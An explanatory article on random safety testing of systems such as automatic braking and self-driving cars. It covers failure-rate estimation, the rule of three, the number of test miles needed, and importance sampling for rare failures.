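# Random sampling and rare failures in safety testing

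## What is a random safety test, and what makes a failure rare?

In random safety testing, testers check a system before people depend on it by running trials under randomly chosen conditions and counting how often it fails. Engineers use this method on self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance software, robots and language models, mostly in simulation when a failure could hurt someone. If the trial conditions are representative of real use, the share of trials that fail is an estimate of how often the system will fail in service. When failures are rare, nearly every trial passes, and even a long string of passes doesn't rule out a dangerous fault.

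How rare a failure is depends on how the testers sample the test conditions. The same fault in the same system can turn up once in two hundred trials with one sampling method and once in two hundred thousand with another.

### A braking system in a simulator

Consider an automatic braking system, the software that stops a car when a person steps into its path. Before each simulation the tester can set four things:

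- the car's speed, from 10 to 60 km/h
- the distance to the crossing point when the pedestrian comes into view, from 20 to 60 metres
- the friction of the road, from 0.1 (ice) to 0.9 (dry asphalt)
- the pedestrian's timing, from 3 seconds ahead of an unbraked car at the crossing point to 3 seconds behind it

These are the test parameters. One value for each of the four, written together as *x*, determines one simulated run with the car and the pedestrian, which ends in a stop, a near miss or a collision. Researchers on self-driving cars call the set of ranges a logical scenario and a single choice of values a concrete scenario. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) adopts these terms.

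The tester also needs a failure criterion, a rule for deciding whether a run failed, such as "the car touched the pedestrian". The choice of rule can change the result a great deal. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) simulated 200,000 encounters in which a pedestrian-sized target crosses the path of a slow car. They replayed every encounter without braking, and again with an ideal brake that reacts as soon as the target is visible in the car's path. Even the ideal brake came too late in 93,840 encounters, which the researchers excluded when they counted misses. That left 34,663 avoidable collisions. The system under test issued no brake command in 8,387 of them, which is 24% of the avoidable collisions but only 4% of all runs. If the system did issue a command, the run did not count as a miss, even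 if the car failed to stop in time. The average command came 0.35 seconds before impact, so a stricter criterion could well give a worse figure from the same simulations.

Software testers call the procedure that applies the criterion an oracle. An oracle can be close to perfect in a simulator, but for a language model it is often a human rater or another model. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, stresses that such judges make mistakes, so changing the judge can look like a change in the system.

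### The failure rate

Write *F(x)* = 1 if the run with settings *x* fails and *F(x)* = 0 if it passes. Write *q(x)* for the distribution from which the tester draws the settings. The failure rate *p* is the average of *F* over *q*:

$$p = \int F(x)\,q(x)\,dx$$

The formula adds up the probabilities of all the settings at which the system fails. Some systems can pass on one run and fail on another with identical settings, because of sensor noise or because a language model picks its words partly by chance. For these systems, *F(x)* is the probability of failure at *x*, and the formula stays the same.

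In random testing, each run's settings are drawn independently from a fixed distribution *q*, so earlier results don't affect the choice of the next test. The simplest estimate of *p*, known as simple Monte Carlo, is the share of runs that fail, so three failures in 1,000 runs give an estimate of 0.003. This is a failure rate per run, which is different from a rate per trip or per mile.

The formula contains *q*, so a braking system has no failure rate of its own. It has one for each distribution of settings.

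### Uniform draws and real roads

Testers mostly draw settings from one of two kinds of distribution. A uniform distribution gives every setting in the allowed range an equal chance of being picked. An operational distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile, gives each setting the same probability it has in real use.

Suppose the braking system has a single weakness, and the car hits the pedestrian only when four conditions all hold at once. Treating the region of failures as a box keeps the arithmetic short, though a real boundary between passing and failing would be curved, since stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The right-hand column gives invented figures for real encounters with pedestrians.

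| Condition | Share of uniform draws | Share of real encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Friction below 0.3 | 25% | 1% |
| Speed above 50 km/h | 20% | 5% |
| Distance below 40 m | 50% | 50% |
| Pedestrian within 0.6 s of the car | 20% | 2% |
| All four together | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200,000 |

The car and its fault are the same in both columns, but the failure rates differ by a factor of a thousand. If a team sampled uniformly and reported a failure rate of 0.5%, that figure would be correct for its simulations but far from the actual rate on the road.

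The bottom row multiplies the shares, which assumes that the conditions are independent, but on real roads they are not. Cars slow down on ice, so the operational rate in this example would probably be even lower. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of dependence in its worked example, where the type of road affects both weather and speed, and the time of day affects traffic.

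A uniform failure rate also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the car. If the tester widens the range of the pedestrian's timing from 3 seconds either side to 30, *p* drops from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000. The tester must also choose a scale, and neither speed nor speed squared, which is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, is a neutral choice. Uniform draws of speed give a speed above 50 km/h 20% of the time, while uniform draws of speed squared do so about 31% of the time.

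Danger can be common when test conditions are drawn uniformly. Pan and colleagues simulated 200,000 crossings, drawing the car's speed uniformly from 3 to 30 km/h and the target's arrival uniformly from 3 seconds early to 3 seconds late. If the car had never braked, only 71,497 of the crossings would have ended without a collision. In a companion set of 200,000 runs, in which a vehicle ahead brakes, only 18 would have. Uniform draws are a sensible way to test an emergency brake, but they don't represent real traffic.

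Random sampling can also make a failure look rarer than it is in use. In the runs with a braking vehicle ahead, the system missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, and all the misses were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle. Uniform sampling seldom produces that situation, but drivers in queues of traffic encounter it many times a day. This fault may therefore be much more common in use than in the test, although the researchers did not measure that.

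The two distributions are easily confused, partly because the terminology varies. In *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013), "classical random testing" means uniform draws and "statistical testing" means draws from an operational profile. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) uses "random testing" for draws from any distribution, ideally the operational one. Practice also varies. A literature review, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), found that some studies took their parameter distributions from recorded driving while others assumed uniform ones. Readers therefore need to know which distribution was used before they can interpret a result described as "we tested 10,000 random scenarios".

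Testers still use uniform sampling partly because the operational distribution is hard to get. A manufacturer normally specifies an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle should work, but Zhao and colleagues point out that this doesn't include how often each condition occurs. Someone has to estimate those frequencies. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) fitted models of human drivers to video of American highway traffic, and they concede that their accident probability is meaningful only to the extent that the traffic distribution can be estimated. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat the real distribution as permanently uncertain, so their measure of the mismatch between a test suite and real driving conditions is an interval instead of a single number.

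The same issue arises with language models, where "real use" differs from one user to the next. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on two reading-comprehension test sets. By simple weighting, a user who draws nine questions in ten from the easier set would get a wrong answer about 13% of the time, compared with about 41% for a user who draws nine in ten from the harder set.

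### Two ways to be rare

The settings can be split into groups, such as icy and dry roads. The failure rate is the sum, over all groups, of how often the group occurs multiplied by how often the system fails within it. A term can be small because the group is rare or because the system rarely fails within it. The braking system in the table fails reliably in one unusual kind of setting, but it is almost always used on good roads. A different system might fail once in 200,000 ordinary encounters on dry roads because its camera software loses track of a pedestrian for half a second. Both systems have the same *p*. A tester who knows about the problem with ice can test on icy roads directly, but road conditions give no clue to the camera fault.

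Only data can show which kind is more common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They take this as a reason not to test only extreme cases, which seems right. But unusual conditions could still be more dangerous. Vehicles spend most of their time in ordinary conditions, so most of their crashes would happen there even if ice were several times more dangerous.

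### Three aims

Testers also want different things from their runs. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three aims for testing a system whose inner workings the tester cannot use:

1. Find any failure, that is, some *x* with *F(x)* = 1. The technical name is falsification.
2. Find the most likely failure, the failing *x* with the highest *q(x)*, where *q* describes the real environment.
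3. Estimate the failure rate *p*.

For the braking system, a run at 60 km/h on sheet ice with the pedestrian 20 metres away would be enough for a tester who wants any failure at all, and an engineer could start debugging from it. The most likely failure is probably near the edge of the failing region, with friction just under 0.3 and speed just over 50 km/h, because cars meet those milder conditions more often. Neither run is enough to show that the failure rate is 1 in 200,000, because that rate depends on the whole failing region and how often real traffic enters it. Focusing on the most likely failure can even mislead a tester, since many less likely failures may have a higher combined probability.

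A method can therefore do well at one aim and badly at another. Suppose a guided search, meaning any method that uses earlier results to choose the next test, finds failures in 40 of 100 runs. Its hit rate, the share of its tests that reveal a failure, is 40%. That result is useful for debugging but not for estimating *p*, because the method steered its runs towards failures. Uniform sampling would find the braking fault after about 200 runs on average, but it would overestimate the failure rate on the road by a factor of a thousand. Random draws from the operational distribution would get the rate right in the long run, but the first failure would take about 200,000 runs on average (how many runs a given level of confidence takes is a separate calculation). The overview in Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* recommends optimisation and related search methods for the first two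 aims. For the failure rate it recommends importance sampling, which draws extra tests where failures are likely and then weights the results to correct for this.

Counting the faults found does not solve the problem, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao illustrates this with a classic study of IBM software, in which many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing just one that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

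Liu and colleagues propose two tests for autonomous vehicles. One puts the vehicle through predefined situations and records whether it passes or fails, much like a driving test. The other estimates its crash rate in simulated traffic modelled on real driving.

### Pass/fail signals and graded scores

The last choice is what to record from each run. A pass/fail signal, also called a binary or sparse signal, records only whether the car hit the pedestrian. A graded score, also called a dense signal, gives every run a number for how close it came to failing, such as the smallest gap in metres between the car and the pedestrian. If the car misses the pedestrian by 10 centimetres in one run and by 9 metres in another, both runs pass, and only the graded score shows the difference.

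A threshold turns a graded score into a pass/fail signal. O'Kelly and colleagues score each simulated drive by its minimum time-to-collision, roughly the fewest seconds the car ever was from hitting something, and count the drive as dangerous when the score is at or below a chosen limit. No one can recover the original scores from a record of passes.

How much a graded score helps random testing depends on how closely it tracks real failures, and some scores are poor guides to danger. Distance alone would rank a car that creeps to a halt half a metre from a pedestrian as worse than one that passes a metre away at 60 km/h, though most people would consider the second more dangerous. Time-to-collision would probably rank the two the other way round.

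Graded scores also matter for methods that train an opponent for the system under test. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It receives a number, called the reward, after its actions, and training adjusts the program to collect more reward over time.

In safety testing, the program can be an adversary that controls the simulated pedestrian and is rewarded for causing a collision. If only a collision earns a reward, the adversary may go through thousands of runs with nothing to learn from. A reward that rises as the gap between the pedestrian and the vehicle shrinks gives it something to learn from after almost every run.

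## How many random tests does it take to find a rare failure?

When each run returns only a pass or a fail, the number of random runs needed depends almost entirely on the failure rate *p*. Finding the first failure takes 1/*p* runs on average, and a tester who wants to be fairly sure of seeing one needs about 3/*p*. Measuring the failure rate to within about 10% takes around 100/*p* runs.

### Waiting for the first failure

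A single run passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, and let *W* be the average number of runs needed to see the first failure. The tester always does at least one run. With probability 1 − *p* that run passes, and the tester then needs another *W* runs on average. So *W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*p*.

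A budget of 1/*p* runs is too small, because it gives only about a 63% chance of seeing a failure. For a 95% chance, the tester needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to fall to 0.05, which means *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, this is about 3/*p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

| Failure rate | Average wait | Runs for a 95% chance of one failure | Chance that 10,000 runs all pass |
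|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 300 | practically zero |
| 1 in 200 (icy-road braking fault, uniform draws) | 200 | about 600 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 200,000 (same fault, real encounters) | 200,000 | about 600,000 | 95% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | about 3 million | 99% |

Raising the chance of finding a failure from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests (4.6/*p* instead of 3/*p*, where *p* is the failure's probability per test). A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests to find with the same confidence.

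Whether 3 million runs is a lot depends on how long each run takes. At one simulation a minute, they would take one computer nearly six years, but a hundred computers could finish in three weeks. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 runs. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would take about 330,000 runs, more than the 300,000 it took to train the humanoid.

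### What a clean record is worth

Testers more often face the reverse problem of working out how high the failure rate *p* could still be after *n* passes and no failures. The probability of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Three hundred clean runs therefore support a claim that *p* is below 1%, and 10,000 clean runs support a claim that it is below 0.03%. Even with *p* below 0.03%, there could still be up to about 300 failures a day if drivers get into the tested situation a million times a day.

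The 95% means that if *p* were above 3/*n*, fewer than one test campaign in twenty would finish without a failure. To calculate the probability that this particular system is safe, a tester also needs some view of *p* before the test. Treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible gives almost exactly the same bound. An engineer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate could justify a tighter bound.

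One failure raises the upper bound on *p* from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and a second raises it to 6.3/*n*. A team that planned to show *p* < 1% with 300 clean runs, but had one failure, would need about 475 runs in total with no more failures. It should decide before starting when it will add runs, because extending the test whenever the result is bad gives a faulty system extra chances to pass.

### Measuring the rate

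The result of each run, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the share of failures in *n* runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing by *p* gives the error relative to the quantity the tester is trying to measure:

$$\text{relative standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

For a relative error of 10%, *n* has to be 100(1 − *p*)/*p*, or about 100/*p*. The expected number of failures is *np*, so the tester needs to see about 100 failures, however rare they are. For a one-in-a-million failure, that takes about 100 million runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

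An estimate can have a tiny absolute error and still be useless. If *p* is one in a million and the tester does 10,000 runs, the estimate will almost always be zero. That is wrong by only 0.000001, but it misses the entire risk. Uesato and colleagues describe a carmaker for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if its accident rate is below one per 100 million miles, and an estimate accurate only to within one accident per million miles can't show whether it is.

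In aerospace, finding a failure can take far more tests. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) presented a runway example at NASA in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. The example is simple enough that the failure probability can be calculated with a formula, and it is about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Simple Monte Carlo would need about 2.5 trillion runs on average to produce one failure, which would take 79 years at a thousand runs a second.

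### How conditions multiply

Failures are often very rare because several things have to go wrong at once. If a failure needs *k* independent parameters to be in the worst tenth of their ranges, a uniform draw meets each condition with probability 1/10 and all of them with probability 10⁻ᵏ. Finding the failure takes an average of 1,000 runs with three such parameters and a million with six. The probability also depends on how wide each condition is. A failure that needs ten parameters to be in the worse half of their ranges has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so it is about as rare as one that needs three in the worst tenth.

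Parameters that don't affect the outcome don't make failures harder to find. If the braking simulator also randomised the colour of parked cars and forty other irrelevant details, each would multiply the failure rate by 1, leaving it unchanged. The formulas above therefore don't include the total number of parameters.

A grid, by contrast, needs 10,000 runs to test ten values of each of four parameters. If the tester adds two irrelevant parameters, the grid grows to a million runs but still covers only the same 10,000 combinations that matter. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives the general result that approximating a function of *d* variables to within an error ε, knowing only that it doesn't change too steeply, takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ evaluations on a grid. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this the "curse of dimensionality". Simple Monte Carlo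 avoids it, although every parameter that matters can still make *p* smaller.

So a simulator with hundreds of parameters isn't necessarily hard to test. Driving is hard to test partly because the relevant conditions also have to occur at the right times. Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), a shorter journal version of their argument, points out that a car's software may misclassify an object in one camera frame without consequence, while a series of such errors can be dangerous. If the software misread one frame in 100 and the errors were independent, the probability of misreading five given frames in a row would be one in ten billion. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because software that misclassifies an object in one frame will probably misclassify it in the next. Multiplying the probabilities for each frame could therefore understate the risk by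 many orders of magnitude.

Methods for speeding up tests also work poorly on long scenes with many road users. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) write in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that most scenario-based methods can handle only short stretches of driving with few other vehicles.

### When uniform draws are faster

As with the icy-road braking fault, uniform sampling finds a failure faster than sampling from real use when the failure lies in a region of the parameter range that real use seldom reaches. If that region makes up 1 in 1,000 of the range but only 1 in a million of real use, the average wait falls from a million runs to 1,000. The raw share of failures then overstates the real risk by a factor of 1,000, which the tester can correct by reweighting the runs by how often their settings occur in use.

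The advantage reverses if real use is concentrated where the fault is, as with slow approaches to stopped traffic.

This also limits what uniform tests can show when none of them fail. Let *M* be the largest factor by which any setting is more common in real use than under uniform draws. The operational failure rate can be at most *M* times the uniform one, so if *n* uniform runs produce no failures, the bound on the operational rate is 3*M*/*n*. With 10,000 runs and *M* = 50, the bound is 1.5%. But *M* grows quickly with the number of parameters. If each of four independent parameters stays within one tenth of its range nearly all the time, *M* is close to 10,000. The bound is then about 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

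### Miles on the road

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one test, the rule of three gives 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death, to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no deadlier than the average driver. They also worked out the miles for more common outcomes and for harder questions:

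| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than for human drivers, given a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

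In the bottom row, the car has an 80% chance of passing. The middle row is another form of the 100-failure rule, since a 20% margin of error at 95% confidence requires 96 deaths.

Kalra and Paddock converted miles into years by imagining a fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year, so it would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

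Their figures are optimistic in that they treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and had since fallen. The 275-million-mile figure also assumes a perfect record, but a car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

But the 11 billion figure applies to a car that is only slightly better than human drivers, and a large improvement takes much less driving to show. If a fleet truly had 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths would be enough to show that it was safer than human drivers, and it would have an 87% chance of meeting that standard.

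Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is within 2% of the RAND figure. The company says this is still too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the RAND benchmark covers all American roads, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the cities where it operates.

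The evidence is much stronger for more common outcomes. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had been in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is about 3 crashes against an expected 58, a gap far too large to be due to chance. A difference in all crashes can be detected over even fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of roughly 50 million Waymo miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

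However, Waymo collected these miles while carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could prove beforehand. Their answer still looks right for deaths.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng argue that rare failures are a problem for training as well as testing. Their "curse of rarity" is that dangerous events are so infrequent that most driving data contain very little information about them. For testing, this is the 1/*p* argument again. In their 2022 preprint, they mention commentators who want self-driving cars to be 2 to 100 times safer than human drivers, which could mean less than one death per 10 billion miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles without a death.

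A neural network learns by repeatedly estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Each estimate is an average over a batch of samples. Let *Y* be one sample's contribution to that average, with mean μ. Let *I* be 1 if the sample is safety-critical and 0 if it isn't, and let ρ be the share of critical samples. Liu and Feng assume that the contributions of non-critical samples average to zero. If so, replacing all of them with zero leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

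It does change the noise. If the typical size of *Y* is the same for critical and uneventful samples, then *E*[*Y*²*I*] = ρ*E*[*Y*²], and

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\frac{E[Y^2 I]}{\rho}-\mu^2\;\ge\;\frac{E[Y^2 I]-\mu^2}{\rho}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(YI)}{\rho}$$

The variance of the ordinary average is therefore at least 1/ρ times that of the filtered one. If one sample in a million is critical, this factor is a million. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ ρ, so this means only that it grows in proportion to 1/ρ.

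Filtering reduces the number of samples needed to estimate the gradient, but it can't make dangerous events more frequent. The gradient shrinks in proportion to ρ, the fraction of samples that are critical. For a given relative precision, the unfiltered average therefore needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ρ², while the filtered average needs a number proportional to 1/ρ, as in counting failures. If one sample in 1,000 is critical, filtering reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about 1,000, but testers still have to draw about 1,000 samples for each critical one.

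The benefit of filtering out uneventful samples depends largely on the assumption that they make large contributions that happen to cancel. Liu and Feng think this roughly holds early in training, when the network's random starting parameters largely determine the gradient. It doesn't hold for a plain count of failures. A passing run adds exactly zero to the count, so there is no noise to filter out, and finding a failure still takes about 1/*p* runs on average. The critical samples also have to include near misses as well as crashes, because the network needs to learn from both.

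Liu and Feng contrast this problem with the curse of dimensionality, which deep learning often handles well. They cite Go, which has about 10³⁶⁰ possible states and in which programs have surpassed human players. One likely reason is that every game of Go ends in a win or a loss that the program can learn from, whereas almost every car journey ends without incident. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events.

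"Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles" (2024) presents the rarity of dangerous events as the main obstacle to self-driving cars, and says that no car able to drive itself without human backup was commercially available at the time. Waymo's record suggests that developers can still get well below the human crash rate, although the rarity of these events makes progress expensive.

### What the formulas assume

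All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, the system stays the same throughout, and the tester recognises a failure when it happens.

Simulated runs are often not fully independent. A team might produce 10,000 tests by taking 100 recorded street scenes and making 100 small variations of each. If the scene largely determines the outcome, 10,000 runs without a failure provide evidence closer to that of 100 independent tests than 10,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate test, which has the same weakness because consecutive miles tend to share the same weather and kind of road.

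Real systems also change during testing. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them up would leave too little data for each. Pooling is reasonable for judging how safe the service has been, but it is less informative about the newest release. If *p* varies from run to run, a clean record still bounds its average over all the runs, but not its latest value. For a type of failure that never occurred in 270 million miles, the pooled bound is about 1.1 per 100 million miles. If ten releases had each driven a tenth of that distance, the bound for the last one alone would be 11 per 100 million. Fixing a fault creates the same problem, because the earlier passes came from the system before the repair.

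Missed failures weaken the bound. If the tester's failure detector catches only half of all failures, *n* runs with no detected failures bound *p* at 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. Missing reports can also distort comparisons. American regulators estimate that about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injuries. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

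False alarms become a burden when failures are very rare. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one passing run in 1,000, and the system fails once in a million runs. A million runs will produce about a thousand false alarms and one real failure, and someone has to check all the flagged runs to find the real failure.

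## How can tests be aimed at failures and still give an unbiased failure rate?

Testers can draw most of their tests from the settings where they expect failures, as long as they know how strongly they favoured those settings and weight each failure to correct for it. This method is called importance sampling. With a good guess about where the failures are, it can cut the number of tests needed by a factor of hundreds or thousands. If the guess leaves out a whole type of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and testers may not be able to tell from the results.

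Uniform draws can produce more failures and still give an unbiased failure rate if each failure is weighted to match real roads. In the icy-road example, 10,000 uniform runs would produce about 50 failures. The failing settings come up 1,000 times as often in uniform draws as on real roads, so each failure should count as a thousandth of a failure. The weighted total is 0.05 failures in 10,000 runs, which gives the correct road rate of 1 in 200,000.

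### Weighting the failures

Let *q(x)* be the operational distribution and *r(x)* the proposal distribution, the altered distribution from which the tester draws. Each run gets a weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{r(x)}$$

Textbooks usually write this ratio as *p(x)/q(x)*, but here *p* is the failure rate. A setting that comes up ten times too often in the tests gets a weight of 1/10. The estimate of the failure rate is the average of the weighted results, where a failure counts as its weight and a pass counts as zero:

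$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,F(x_i)$$

To see that this is unbiased, take the average over all the draws the proposal could produce:

$$E_r[w(x)F(x)]=\int \frac{q(x)}{r(x)}\,F(x)\,r(x)\,dx=\int F(x)\,q(x)\,dx=p$$

The proposal cancels out, but only if *r(x)* is above zero at every setting that can occur in real use and where the system can fail. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) state the same condition in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*.

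"Unbiased" means only that the estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the whole test campaign. How far a single estimate is likely to stray depends on its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\int \frac{F(x)\,q(x)^2}{r(x)}\,dx-p^2\right)$$

If *r* equals *q*, this reduces to *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, the variance of simple Monte Carlo. The integral becomes very large if *r* is tiny at a failing setting that is common in real use. Testing a failing setting too rarely can therefore make the estimate unreliable, which is worse than wasting some runs on harmless settings.

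For a system that always gives the same result at the same settings, there is a perfect proposal:

$$r^*(x)=\frac{F(x)\,q(x)}{p}$$

The ideal proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in real use. Every weight then equals the failure rate *p*, so a single test gives the exact answer. A tester would need to know *p* and the whole failing region to use this proposal, which would make the test unnecessary. But it is still a useful target, and most of the methods below approximate it. Like the ideal one, a good proposal should concentrate on the likely failures, which aren't necessarily the most severe ones.

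### A worked example

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 runs under real conditions. The engineers know that all the failures lie in one region, perhaps driving on ice in the dark, which comes up once in 1,000 runs. One run in ten in this region therefore fails. The failures are spread evenly through it, and the engineers can't narrow it down further.

They send half their tests to the region and draw the other half from the original distribution. For any setting in the region, the proposal is

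$$r(x)=0.5\times\frac{q(x)}{0.001}+0.5\times q(x)=500.5\,q(x)$$

Each failure in the region has a weight of 1/500.5, or about 0.002. Slightly more than half of all tests land there, and a tenth of those fail, so the hit rate is about 5%.

The weighted result of one test has a mean of 0.0001 and a mean square of 0.05005 × (1/500.5)², or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing the mean square by *p*² and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of about 19 per test. For a relative error of 10%, the relative variance of the average has to be 0.01, which takes about 1,900 tests, compared with about a million for simple Monte Carlo.

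In those 1,900 tests, the engineers would see about 95 failures. Weighted by 1/500.5 each, the failures add up to 0.19, and dividing by 1,900 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.0001. The engineers need roughly 100 failures for 10% precision, as with simple Monte Carlo, but the failures occur 500 times as often.

If the engineers sent every test to the known region, each failure would have a weight of 0.001, and about 900 tests would be enough. Including the original draws therefore requires about 1,000 extra tests, and so far the engineers have gained nothing from those draws.

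### A failure nobody expected

Now suppose the system has a second fault, outside the known region, that also causes a failure once in 10,000 runs. The true failure rate is 2 in 10,000.

If the engineers send every test to the known region, they will never see the second fault. Their 900 tests will give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10%, but the true rate lies far outside that margin of error because it includes the second fault. More tests would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. A check for uneven weights wouldn't detect the problem, because every weight is exactly 0.001.

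Drawing half the tests from the original distribution makes the estimate unbiased again, so its errors average out over many campaigns, but 1,900 tests are no longer enough for a single campaign. Only 950 of them come from that distribution, and there is a 91% chance that none of those hits the second fault. The engineers would then report about 1 in 10,000, as before. If one hits it, that failure has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to nearly 12 in 10,000, six times the true rate.

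| Where the tests go | Tests for 10% error, known region only | Tests for 10% error, with the second fault |
|---|---|---|
| All from the original distribution | about 1 million | about 500,000 |
| Half to the known region, half original | about 1,900 | about 500,000 |
| All to the known region | about 900 | impossible, since the estimate settles at half the true rate |

The second fault removes almost all of the mixed proposal's advantage over simple Monte Carlo. Importance sampling makes failures easier to measure only if the proposal favours them, and all other failures remain about as hard to measure as before.

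The original draws are still useful because they limit how often unexpected failures can occur. By the rule of three, 950 original draws with no failure outside the known region show with 95% confidence that such failures occur in less than about 0.3% of runs. That limit is 30 times the estimate itself, so an engineer who reports only the 10% error leaves out the larger uncertainty. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 original draws with no such failures, many more than 1,900 but far fewer than a million.

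A proposal that samples the second region very rarely can be almost as bad as one that never does. Most campaigns miss the fault, and the occasional failure found there gets an enormous weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

### Putting a limit on the weights

Drawing some tests from the original distribution also prevents very large weights. If a share α of the tests goes to the suspected region and the rest come from the original distribution, *r(x)* is at least (1 − α)*q(x)* everywhere. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 for an even split. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture.

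Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to derive an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The usual bounds for counts don't apply, because a weighted failure no longer counts as exactly 1. Their bound is the estimate plus a margin for the variation seen in the results and a further margin for failures that may have gone unseen. The last margin is the largest possible weight multiplied by

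$$\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where β is the chance that the bound is wrong. In the worked example, with 1,900 tests, β = 0.05 and a maximum weight of 2, it comes to about 0.9%. The guaranteed bound is therefore about 90 times the estimate of 0.01%. It is so much higher because it holds wherever the failures are, while the 10% error holds only if the engineers are right about where to look.

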